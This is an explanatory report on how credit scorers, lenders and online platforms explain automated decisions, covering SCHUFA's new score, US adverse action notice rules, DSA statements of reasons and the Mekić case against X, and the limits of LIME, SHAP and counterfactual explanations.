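If the new score were much worse at predicting defaults, lenders might refuse more people who would have paid. SCHUFA says that the score's predictions remain highly accurate and that tests by corporate customers confirmed this. Huertas reports the claim without figures, so it is hard to know how much accuracy, if any, was lost.

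A proper comparison would calculate both scores from people's data at some past date and check which better predicted who would later fail to pay. SCHUFA may well have the data to do this. It reportedly tests its scores on old consumer data, which it passes to companies without telling the people concerned (ntv's *Schufa speichert Daten offenbar länger als bisher bekannt* (2026)).

SCHUFA reports that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9% moved to a better one and 8% moved to a worse one, most often from "excellent" to "good". With so many people in the same class, a collapse in accuracy is unlikely, but the classes are too broad for these figures to reveal a modest loss. Huertas advises lenders to check whether twelve criteria give them enough detail.

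### People who asked why their score fell

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, published in June 2026 by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May. Many of these people said their score had fallen although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One person with more than 300,000 euros in accessible funds and no debts scored 695. Another said the old system had raised their score a day before the new one lowered it.

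Some of these people asked SCHUFA for reasons. A consumer in Bavaria received a general explanation that did not address their specific questions. Another was told that the score was correct and could not be changed. A third had written in early April and had heard nothing by early May. A fourth wanted to correct the date from which SCHUFA counted their time at an address, because that time can be worth up to 94 points. SCHUFA asked for an official certificate, which the consumer would have to pay for, and did not say where it had got its own date.

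These cases cannot show how often this happens, as vzbv itself warns. Advice centres write up the cases that strike them as unusual, and people who understood their score from the table had little reason to visit one. Still, the report shows that a company can publish its whole scoring rule and go on sending standard answers.

One problem is that the table explains a person's score but not why it fell. To explain why someone dropped from "excellent" to "good", SCHUFA would have to compare the new model with the old one, which it has not published in the same way. If SCHUFA's 8% figure applies to everyone on file, more than five million people moved down a class. "We changed the model" is a real reason for all of them, but it is also standard text. SCHUFA could also have given each person their points and shown where they had lost the most.

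SCHUFA told consumers that they could not compare the old and new values directly. It has also responded to criticism by saying it is working on a solution for people who lose points by switching providers, according to vzbv. It tells those who suspect discrimination that age, origin, sex and name are not among the criteria, the consumer finance site Biallo reports.

### A clear rule can still seem unfair

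Many of the complaints came from people who understood the rule. One consumer in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another objected that giving points for an old credit card seemed to reward people for living on credit. Others disliked losing points for moving to a cheaper bank account.

SCHUFA justifies the address criterion with statistics showing that people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether the rule is fair. The invented woman moved for a job that may well have improved her finances, but she gets 6 points out of 94 because other people who moved had trouble paying. To judge the rule, she would also want to know how much the address adds to the prediction once SCHUFA has counted everything else, which the published points do not show.

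The property criterion, which gives 55 points to someone with a mortgage and none to a tenant, raises a similar problem. SCHUFA points out that people with property loans default less often, partly because banks vet them thoroughly. A tenant who always pays the rent can understand this reasoning and still resent it.

The effect of age is harder to judge. Age is not a criterion, but three criteria worth up to 244 points together measure how long something has lasted. A 22-year-old who opened a first account at 18 gets 23 of the 69 points for bank contracts, however careful they have been. But if they have always lived with their parents, they get all 94 points for their address, while a 50-year-old who moved last month gets none. A consumer advice centre quoted in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?* thought young people's complaints were only partly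 justified. SCHUFA expects young people to benefit because the new score rises faster when people pay reliably.

Some of this anger is a sign that the explanation works. Before SCHUFA published the rule, consumers could hardly object that a credit card takes fifteen years to earn full points. But the right to an explanation doesn't give them a right to a better rule. They can correct a wrong address date, while only a court, a legislator or SCHUFA itself could remove the address criterion. A few people told advice centres that they felt forced to think about their score before switching providers, which suggests that a usable explanation can also push people into worse deals.

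### The lender still decides

Consumers and companies see the same number only if the company has switched to the new score. In March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, according to Huertas. SCHUFA gives the same share and says the new users included eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest to be using the new score by the end of 2026. The rest have until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch.

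Until then, a company may refuse a consumer because of an old score, and the consumer may then look up the new score and find that it is good. CK faced a similar mismatch.

Some differences will remain after 2028. Since summer 2025 SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy further data from a pool of 40 criteria. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises these findings by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new score replaces only the six industry scores.

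Lenders have a reasonable case for wanting more. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) points out that a bank should not judge a 500,000-euro mortgage the same way as a 5,000-euro consumer loan, but the trade magazine still accuses SCHUFA of trampling on the trust it had just begun to earn. The mortgage score uses different criteria and weights, so the public table may not apply to a home buyer who was refused a loan.

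A lender that uses the new score still makes its own decision. It sets the minimum score and can add information such as income, which is not among the twelve criteria. The credit card applicant in Berlin had a good SCHUFA score, and even a perfect explanation of it would not have shown him why the bank's software rejected him.

A bank could even turn the published criteria into a new standard answer by pasting all twelve into every refusal letter. Huertas tells lenders that they may refer to the criteria but should tailor the explanation to the decision.

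vzbv wants companies that refuse a customer to state the score, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision. The pass mark would help as well. Suppose a bank turned down the invented woman solely because she had 628 points and needed 650. She could work out that she will gain 38 points once her new current account is more than a year old, and apply again then.

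## What do American credit refusal notices show?

American lenders must give a refused applicant reasons, however they made the decision. They cannot avoid this duty by saying that a human was involved, as several European companies have tried to do.

The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion and age. Congress added the notice requirement in 1976. The details are in Regulation B and its official commentary, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, now maintains. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants would be able to correct mistakes or improve their credit.

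### What the letter must contain

A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The rules cover both personal and business loans but are looser for larger businesses.

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender that refuses credit has 30 days after receiving a complete application to either give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. The second option resembles an access request under the GDPR, except that the applicant learns about her right from the refusal.

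Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, including the principal ones. Two common statements are not enough on their own. One is that the lender refused the applicant because of its internal standards or policies, which is what the invented lender's template amounted to. The other is that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. "You scored 560 and needed 600" would therefore be inadequate by itself, although it is more informative than many of the European replies.

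The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, rules out several other ways of avoiding the real reason. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot say it refused an application for being incomplete. If its software automatically rejects anyone who has been bankrupt, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

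A lender also cannot omit a principal reason because it looks odd. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which the lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. This requirement is the part of the duty most likely to influence the model itself, since a lender may not want to defend such a factor to thousands of customers.

Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. It also lets lenders leave out how or why a factor counted against someone, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that "length of residence" means too short. "Number of credit accounts" would be harder to interpret, because a model might penalise either too few or too many. A letter giving that reason could comply with the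 rules and still leave an applicant unsure what to do, and if she guessed wrong, she could close accounts that were helping her.

### A separate list for the credit score

Refused applicants often receive a second set of reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a lender that used a credit score in its decision must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of enquiries is one of them.

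These factors explain the score, and according to the commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the ECOA. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because the loan is too large for her income. Her credit score was acceptable, though it would have been higher if she had owed less on her credit cards. A letter that listed only her card balances would accurately explain the score but mislead her about the refusal. She might spend a year paying off her cards and be refused again. If she receives both lists, she has the information she needs, provided she notices which one explains the refusal.

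The ECOA's duty applies only to creditors, while the FCRA's applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, as the CFPB pointed out in 2023. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a credit report must therefore send a notice too.

PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. It also notes that a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender got her rental history. The FCRA requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from outside sources. If the applicant uploaded the rent records herself, the lender does not have to make that disclosure, but the ECOA still requires it to give her its principal reasons for the refusal.

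### How lenders pick the principal reasons

A lender using a scorecard can compare the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average, as in the invented example. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the principal reasons. Each has a numeric reason code that stands for a stock phrase, which the software prints in the letter.

The commentary accepts comparing the applicant with either group in that example, those who just passed or all applicants, or using any other method that gives substantially similar results.

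A machine-learned model usually has no table of points, so lenders have none to subtract. They can instead use feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its inputs. A common version, based on Shapley values from game theory, replaces a reference applicant's details one at a time with those of the person refused.

For example, suppose a model estimates a 4% risk of default for a typical approved applicant and 13% for a refused applicant who differs only in having high card balances and a newly opened account. High balances alone would raise the risk from 4% to 8%, and a new account alone would raise it to 5%. Together they add nine percentage points, more than the sum of their separate effects, so the share of the increase attributed to each depends on which one the software changes first.

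| Order of changes | Added by high balances | Added by new account |
|---|---|---|
| Balances first | 4 | 5 |
| New account first | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 3 |

The Shapley method averages over all possible orders. High balances get six of the nine points and become the first reason. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so for large models the software has to estimate the averages.

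On an ordinary scorecard, which adds up points for each factor, this method gives the same shortfalls as the subtraction above if the comparison group is the same. It is therefore a natural extension of what the commentary accepts, but the commentary deals with scorecards and does not mention feature attribution.

Lenders must also decide how to group inputs. A model might use twelve inputs about where an applicant shops, each adding half a percentage point to her risk, while one late payment adds two points. If the lender ranks the inputs individually, the late payment comes first and her shopping may not appear at all. If it groups them, shopping adds six points and becomes the main reason. The commentary says that lenders may not leave out a principal reason, but it does not say how to group inputs. A lender that does not want customers to know it studies their shopping could therefore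 rank the inputs individually and keep shopping out of its letters without stating anything false.

### Models that lenders cannot explain

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for its decisions. It added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

The CFPB's position was stricter than the CJEU's later ruling in CK's case, which did not require companies to give up models they cannot explain. The CFPB also warned in its circular that explanation tools only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models.

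Research published the same year suggested that checking was at least sometimes feasible. FinRegLab, an American non-profit research group, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies, along with some free ones, on lending models. In one test, they altered the inputs a tool had named and measured whether the model's prediction changed more than when they altered randomly chosen inputs. Some tools did well even on complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. The study is more than four years old, so its ranking of tools matters less than its method, which a lender could apply to its own model.

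In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of car lenders, some of which used scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons produced accurate results, according to *CFS Bites of the Month*, a summary by the law firm Hudson Cook. They therefore had no good grounds for believing that the reasons were right, and their customers could not tell this from the letters. The examiners did not necessarily find that the reasons were wrong.

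In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used an algorithm in its lending decisions. Most of the allegations were about discrimination, including through a variable based on default rates at applicants' colleges. But the attorney general also alleged that the company's refusal notices had not given applicants accurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to her office. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the notices or what they should have said.

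### The form that lenders copy

The best-known sample letter in Regulation B has a checklist of about two dozen reasons, including "length of employment", "bankruptcy" and "limited credit experience", followed by a box for anything else. Lenders do not have to use it, but using it properly protects them from claims that their letter has the wrong form, so they take more risk if they write their own reasons.

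Under the regulation, a lender may not just tick the closest reason on the form if the factors it used are not listed. It should add the actual reasons or substitute them for the printed ones.

In 1983, General Motors Acceptance Corporation lost on this point in a federal appeals court. It had refused a car loan to a man named Fischl and told him, in words from the official checklist, that his credit references were insufficient. The court found this too vague because it did not tell him what the company had held against his credit history. He might have concluded that he should supply more references.

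Forty years later the CFPB was still warning lenders about the same habit. Its second circular, CFPB (2023), repeated that reasons must accurately describe the factors a lender considered. According to the part of the text reprinted by Compliance Alliance, a compliance service for banks, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form lists "insufficient credit references".

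The circular's other example, which requires more detail, is a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops or what she buys. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The lender would probably have to disclose the details that counted against her, such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. If she learns that her limit fell because of a shop's location, she can object that the lender is penalising her neighbourhood, whereas "purchasing history" gives her very little to dispute.

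### Between a reason and a template

A properly completed American notice is short and more specific to the person than most of the European replies. It also normally reaches people who would not have thought to send an access request.

The notice is much less informative than SCHUFA's table of points. The applicant learns which factors hurt her, but the lender does not have to tell her how much each one counted, how far she fell short or what would have been enough, so it could comply with the ECOA without giving her a counterfactual explanation. Neither statute requires anyone to check whether applicants understand the phrases or can act on them.

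One advantage of standard phrases over personal explanations is that researchers can count them. Many American mortgage lenders must report their reasons for refusal to the federal government in a few fixed categories, such as credit history and debt-to-income ratio. Researchers can then compare lenders or see whether different groups of applicants receive different reasons, which would be very hard with thousands of individually written explanations.

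The drawback of tick-box reasons is that two applicants with different problems may get the same ticked box. "Limited credit experience" could describe a student with her first card or an immigrant with twenty years of credit in another country. A reader who compared a lender's letters might also find that nearly all of them gave the same two reasons. Only someone with access to the model could tell whether the lender was being lazy or most of its applicants really did fail for those reasons.

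The form probably works reasonably well when a lender relies on the factors it lists, such as income, debts and late payments. It works worst for the models that most need explaining. If a model uses shopping data or a thousand other inputs, the nearest printed phrase may be vague or false. The rules then require the lender to write a new one, but no regulator has approved that wording, so the lender has an incentive to use the safer printed phrase.

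### What is still in force

The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars, but the rules they interpreted remain.

| Rule or guidance | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ECOA duty to give specific reasons | In force |
| FCRA duty to disclose a score's key factors | In force |
| Regulation B's notice rules, commentary and sample forms | In force |
| 2022 circular on complex models | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
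| 2023 circular on the checklist | Withdrawn in May 2025 |

Under new leadership, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. In CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also argued that it needed less guidance because it was doing less enforcement, and that companies knew the documents were not binding. It claimed that much of the old guidance went beyond the law, but did not say this about either of these circulars, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

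The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, advises lawyers that withdrawing the circulars changed no statute, regulation or official commentary, and that courts can still find their reasoning persuasive (NCLC (2025)). This seems right for most of the circulars' content. The ban on ticking the closest box, for example, comes from the commentary on the sample forms. The shopping example and the explicit statement that lenders may not use models they cannot explain are easier to challenge. A court could reach the same conclusions from the words "specific" and "accurately describe", but a lender can now argue that the regulator no longer endorses them.

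Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. A later trade magazine column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), described a "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the 2022 one. The CFPB's own *Recent updates* list does not include it, and the number may be an error for 2022-03, so lenders should not assume that the guidance has been reinstated.

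The July 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change its notice rules. They concern lenders' liability for neutral policies that harm one group more than another, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to the official summary in CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026). Two organisations sued over the changes in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

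The amendments may still make the notices less useful. Previously, an applicant who learned that a lender had counted where she shops against her could argue under Regulation B that this factor disproportionately harms one racial group. If the new rule survives the lawsuit, the notice will still give her that reason, but her legal claim will be weaker.

Supervision has changed more than the text of the rules. The agency announced in April 2025 that it would cut its examinations by at least half, and it later closed about 40% of its pending investigations, according to CFPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026). Applicants cannot find out for themselves whether a lender has validated its reasons, and fewer examinations make it less likely that anyone else will. The agency has also decided to stop publishing consumers' written complaints unless the law requires it, which removes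 one way for outsiders to learn what refused applicants were told.

Refusal notices nevertheless remain among the new leadership's priorities. The agency is checking whether banks comply with the notice rules as part of a campaign against "debanking", in which banks allegedly turn customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The previous leadership valued the notices mainly as a check on algorithms and discrimination, so a duty to give reasons can evidently serve people with quite different suspicions about why banks refuse customers.

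States can fill some of the gap, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

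## What reasons do online platforms give for removing posts and accounts?

Online platforms give far more reasons than lenders do. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million reasons from eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or account because they consider the content illegal or contrary to their own terms. Restrictions include removing, hiding or demoting a post, stopping payments for it, and suspending an account. Platforms must send the statement even if the user does not ask for it. As in American credit law, the duty applies whether software or an employee made the decision. The exceptions are narrow and mainly cover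 spam.

According to the text of the article, which the Court of Amsterdam (2024) set out in a ruling on the social network X, the statement must include:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long
- the facts behind it, including whether somebody reported the content
- whether the platform used automated means to find the content or to decide
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content breaches it
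- how to appeal

The statement must also be as specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. As written, this duty is clearer than the GDPR's. A platform that writes only "you broke our rules" omits both the rule and the reason the post broke it.

### A form with menus

Platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023 and listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026 (Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*).

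The European Commission's *API and Schema* describes the form that platforms fill in. Platforms use menus to choose the type of restriction, the kind of content and a category such as "violence" or "scams and/or fraud". They must also say whether the content was illegal or only against their terms. If they rely on their terms, they must complete three text fields: the facts (up to 5,000 characters), the term (500) and why the content breaches it (2,000). More precise keywords and a link to the terms are optional.

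According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database contains neither the restricted content nor the user's options for appeal. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a reason with the post it refers to.

Platforms pick their reasons from menus, which makes entries look alike even when the decisions were different. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) argues that the categories make this worse because they overlap. A marketplace that removes a banned product can choose either "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has its own keyword for goods the platform does not permit. The second category always applies to a product that the platform's terms prohibit. It may also be the only category that fits when a seller has failed an identity check, because most of the others describe a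 harm.

Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1, sort the terms of 31 services into the categories. It chose the catch-all for 21.4% of its assignments, more than any other category. This result adds little because a human reader seldom agreed with the model's choices. However, the overlap is visible in the form itself.

### What the entries contain

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used a sample of 131 million statements from all the very large platforms then in the database. According to Ranucci and colleagues, more than 99.8% of them cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. Ranucci and colleagues also treat this figure as the share that used the catch-all category. That seems to be a mistake, because the form records the ground and the category separately, so a platform can cite its terms and still choose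 "violence" as the category.

A platform can reasonably cite its terms when it removes content. This saves it from judging the content under the laws of 27 countries, and the terms usually prohibit illegal content anyway. Snapchat, the only one of the eight platforms in the 2026 study to use the relevant field systematically, marked 28.9% of its decisions under its terms as also involving illegal content. Telling users which term they broke, and how, also gives them something specific to dispute.

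In an early audit, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, found that platforms seldom used the database's optional fields. Kaushal and colleagues found that the free text was often formulaic and machine-generated. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, reported that TikTok took nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. There was no corresponding difference in the depth of the two platforms' reasoning.

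Later studies also found uninformative explanations. Ranucci and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Groesch and others in which nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category. They also cite Eßer and Spanakis, who examined 100 TikTok statements in 2025 and found many catch-all phrases, both in the statements and in the terms they referred to.

Brandes read 25 statements from 25 platforms, nearly all from 2 November 2026. In 18 of them, no text field explained why the item broke the rule. The other seven included one rejecting a photo for a "Photo Quality Issue" and one restricting an item "because it contains pre-owned products". Only one statement passed a stricter test, which required a fact about the particular item. It told a developer that a browser extension requested two named permissions it did not use, which the developer can check and fix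 quickly.

One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another listed five possible reasons and used a keyword indicating that the content was not in German, but recorded its language as German. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the grading, which Brandes then checked. But the examples show that a mandatory text field achieves little if nobody reads it.

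All these studies examined the public copies. A platform has to remove personal data before it files a statement, so the user may have received a more specific explanation. Researchers would need to collect the original notices from users to find out, much as others did with the insurers' letters.

### Conflicts with the platforms' own reports

Large platforms also publish regular transparency reports with totals of their moderation decisions. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, which makes the two sources easier to compare. Trujillo and colleagues did this for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms:

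| Platform, second half of 2025 | Entries in the database (millions) | Actions in its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Mislabelled entries cannot explain the largest gaps. Snapchat's 0.69 million entries were 28% of everything it filed, so it filed only about 2.4 million in total, but its report lists nearly 20 million actions. Spam may explain some of the difference, because platforms do not have to give a statement of reasons for it. For the rest, either the reports are wrong or millions of decisions are missing from the database.

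The sources also conflict on automation. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not mark a single entry as fully automated. Article 17 entitles users to know whether software was involved, and their right to an explanation under the GDPR may depend on whether the decision was fully automated.

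### What uniform categories are good for

One reasonable argument for standard entries is that nobody could compare billions of explanations if every platform wrote each one in its own words. In the first audit, Trujillo and others called the database an unprecedented resource for tracking and comparing moderation decisions. Kaushal and colleagues called it revolutionary compared with transparency reports, which give only totals. Without the database, researchers could not have noticed that X reported almost no automation. In *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, Tessa and colleagues (2025) proposed also checking the entries against platforms' internal data.

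However, the entries are comparable only if platforms use the menus in the same way. Pinterest filed all its content under "other" and nearly always described it as a "Pin", which can be an image or a video. Facebook and Instagram also filed more than three quarters of their entries under "other", but used it for accounts. A platform that uses standard categories can still tell the user more. For example, it could choose "scams and/or fraud" for the database and add a sentence to the user's notice saying which claim in the advertisement was false.

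### A hidden restriction on X

In a Dutch case, X (formerly Twitter) restricted the paid account of Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, without telling him. In October 2023 he posted a link to a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child sexual abuse. X's software restricted his account because of certain words in the post. His name stopped appearing as a search suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who did not follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. He learned of the restrictions from other users.

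Mekić wrote to X and got an automatic reply that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". X lifted the restriction after five days, again without telling him. In a message dated November, X said it had automated mechanisms to analyse posts that might be associated with child sexual exploitation, and might restrict their reach. X could have sent this message to any user. Its lawyers did not identify the post that had led to the restriction until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

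He brought two cases without a lawyer. In the DSA case, the Court of Amsterdam held in July 2024 that hiding an account restricts the visibility of its posts, so X owed him a statement of reasons. None of X's three messages met that requirement. He could not tell from the first that X had restricted him, the second was far too general, and the third did not mention the extent of the restriction or how to appeal. X argued that it could not be expected to explain every restriction on such a large platform. The court replied that large platforms have stricter duties under the DSA.

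But the court refused to order a better statement or to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because by then Mekić knew why it had restricted him. It awarded him $1.87 for breach of contract, the part of his subscription fee for the time he was restricted. A platform that gives no explanation until a user sues may therefore owe very little in damages.

Mekić got more from the GDPR case. X had answered his access request by referring him to its privacy policy. It argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the software's parameters. The Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) rejected this argument because nobody had taken part in restricting his account. X marks nearly all its database entries as not automated, yet it had evidently let software alone make this decision. The court also found the effect serious because Mekić used the account for work and could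 have suffered if people associated him with child abuse.

X had to disclose the factors behind the decision in enough detail for him to understand it. It also had to give him any labels and reputation scores attached to his account, and the account's record in Guano, an internal log of actions on accounts. The court set a penalty of 4,000 euros for each day of delay.

X handed over the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets, and appealed. The appeal judges read the full notes and examined X's objections section by section, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). They rejected most of them, because X had pointed only to general risks and could not explain how showing Mekić his own labels would help anyone get round its systems. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots. The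 ruling came in April 2026, two and a half years into a dispute over a five-day restriction. Until then, Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

In March 2025, the Dutch consumer and market authority rejected his request to act against X. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, Van Bruggen (2026) told the Dutch parliament on behalf of the government that the authority sets its own priorities and may take a pending civil case into account. By August 2024, the European Commission was investigating whether Facebook and Instagram complied with Article 17, according to Leerssen (2024) in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*. Leerssen saw a serious lack of compliance with the article across the major platforms.

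### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Users can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute settlement body, whose decisions are not binding. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users had contested 165 million decisions with the platforms by early 2026, and that the platforms overturned about 30%. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculated an overturn rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025 from the reports of very large platforms that disclosed outcomes.

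People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so these rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. A reversal also doesn't mean the stated reason was false. If X had told Mekić at once that its software had reacted to words in his post, it would have given him the real reason for a bad decision, and he could have pointed out the mistake the same day.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that covers six platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, overturned more than three quarters of the first 1,500 decisions it ruled on, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. That share overstates how often the platforms were wrong, because the centre often ruled for the user when a platform sent it no details. In one group of cases where it reviewed the content, it overturned about two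 thirds, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025).

Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes because YouTube sent it no content. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data.

People who lose their accounts find it especially hard to challenge the platform's reasons. When Appeals Centre Europe published its 2026 report, it wrote that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content behind the suspension in the vast majority of account disputes. If a platform writes that someone repeatedly broke its rules, the centre cannot check that reason without seeing the posts.

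## Is the stated reason the one that decided the case?

A company can name a specific payment or post and still be wrong about what led to its decision. A lender with a scorecard can read the reason off its table of points. Nobody can do that with a model that combines a thousand decision trees, so the company runs a second program, which tests the model and produces an explanation after the decision. The letter to the customer repeats what that program found.

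### How explanation programs work

One of the best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's data and change some details in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a simple formula, using only a few factors, to the model's outputs.

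The factors with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation. The formula is like a straight line drawn along a short stretch of a curve, and it works well if the curve is nearly straight there. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model bends sharply even close to the applicant. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result. A lender could also include that measurement in a refusal letter.

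Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses the same Shapley averaging that lenders can use to rank their reason codes. The baseline is usually the model's average output. With two factors, A and B, averaging over both orders gives:

share of A = ½ × (output with A alone − baseline) + ½ × (output with A and B − output with B alone)

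To get the output "with A alone", the program fills in B with values from other people.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only way of dividing a model's output into shares that satisfies three conditions: the shares and the baseline add up to the output, a missing factor gets no share, and a factor's share never falls if the model changes to depend on it more. The proof doesn't make SHAP the one correct explanation, because a refused applicant may not need the output divided into shares.

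A counterfactual search tries changes to the applicant's data until the model's decision flips, then looks for smaller changes that also flip it and returns the smallest it found.

### Two flags

Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide who may pay by invoice. The model adds 100 risk points, enough for a refusal, if the customer is using a new device and the delivery address differs from the billing address. Either condition alone adds nothing. A customer meets both conditions, so the shop refuses her.

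The Shapley values average the points each flag adds to a clean file over the two possible orders. Whether the device flag or the address flag goes on first, the first adds 0 points and the second adds 100, so each flag averages 50 points.

The shop could instead remove one flag at a time from the customer's file. The score drops by 100 each time, so each flag seems to be worth 100. But if the shop adds one flag at a time to a clean file, each seems to be worth nothing.

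| Calculation | Model that needs both flags | Model that needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 50 each | 50 each |
| Removing one flag from her file | 100 each | 0 each |
| Adding one flag to a clean file | 0 each | 100 each |

All these calculations are correct, but they would lead to different letters. Using her old device would remove all 100 points from the customer's score, but if she reads that her new device accounted for half of her risk, she would expect the switch to remove only half of them.

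The right-hand column shows a different model, which adds 100 points if at least one flag is on. The Shapley values are the same, but the customer now has to clear both flags to be accepted. So two customers could get identical SHAP explanations but need different advice. In the original case, the shop could avoid this problem by writing, "We refused you because both flags were on. Neither would have counted on its own."

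LIME can give another answer. If it tries all four combinations of the flags, it gives each flag a weight between 50 and 100, depending on how strongly it favours cases close to the real one. For example, the weight is about 67 if a case with one flag changed counts half as much as the real one and a case with both changed counts a quarter as much.

A counterfactual search finds two equally small changes that would each alter the decision. The customer could use her old device or have the goods sent to her billing address. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and finds that nearly all existing programs produce sufficient ones. Using the old device would be sufficient here but not necessary. A customer told about only one option may think it is the only one.

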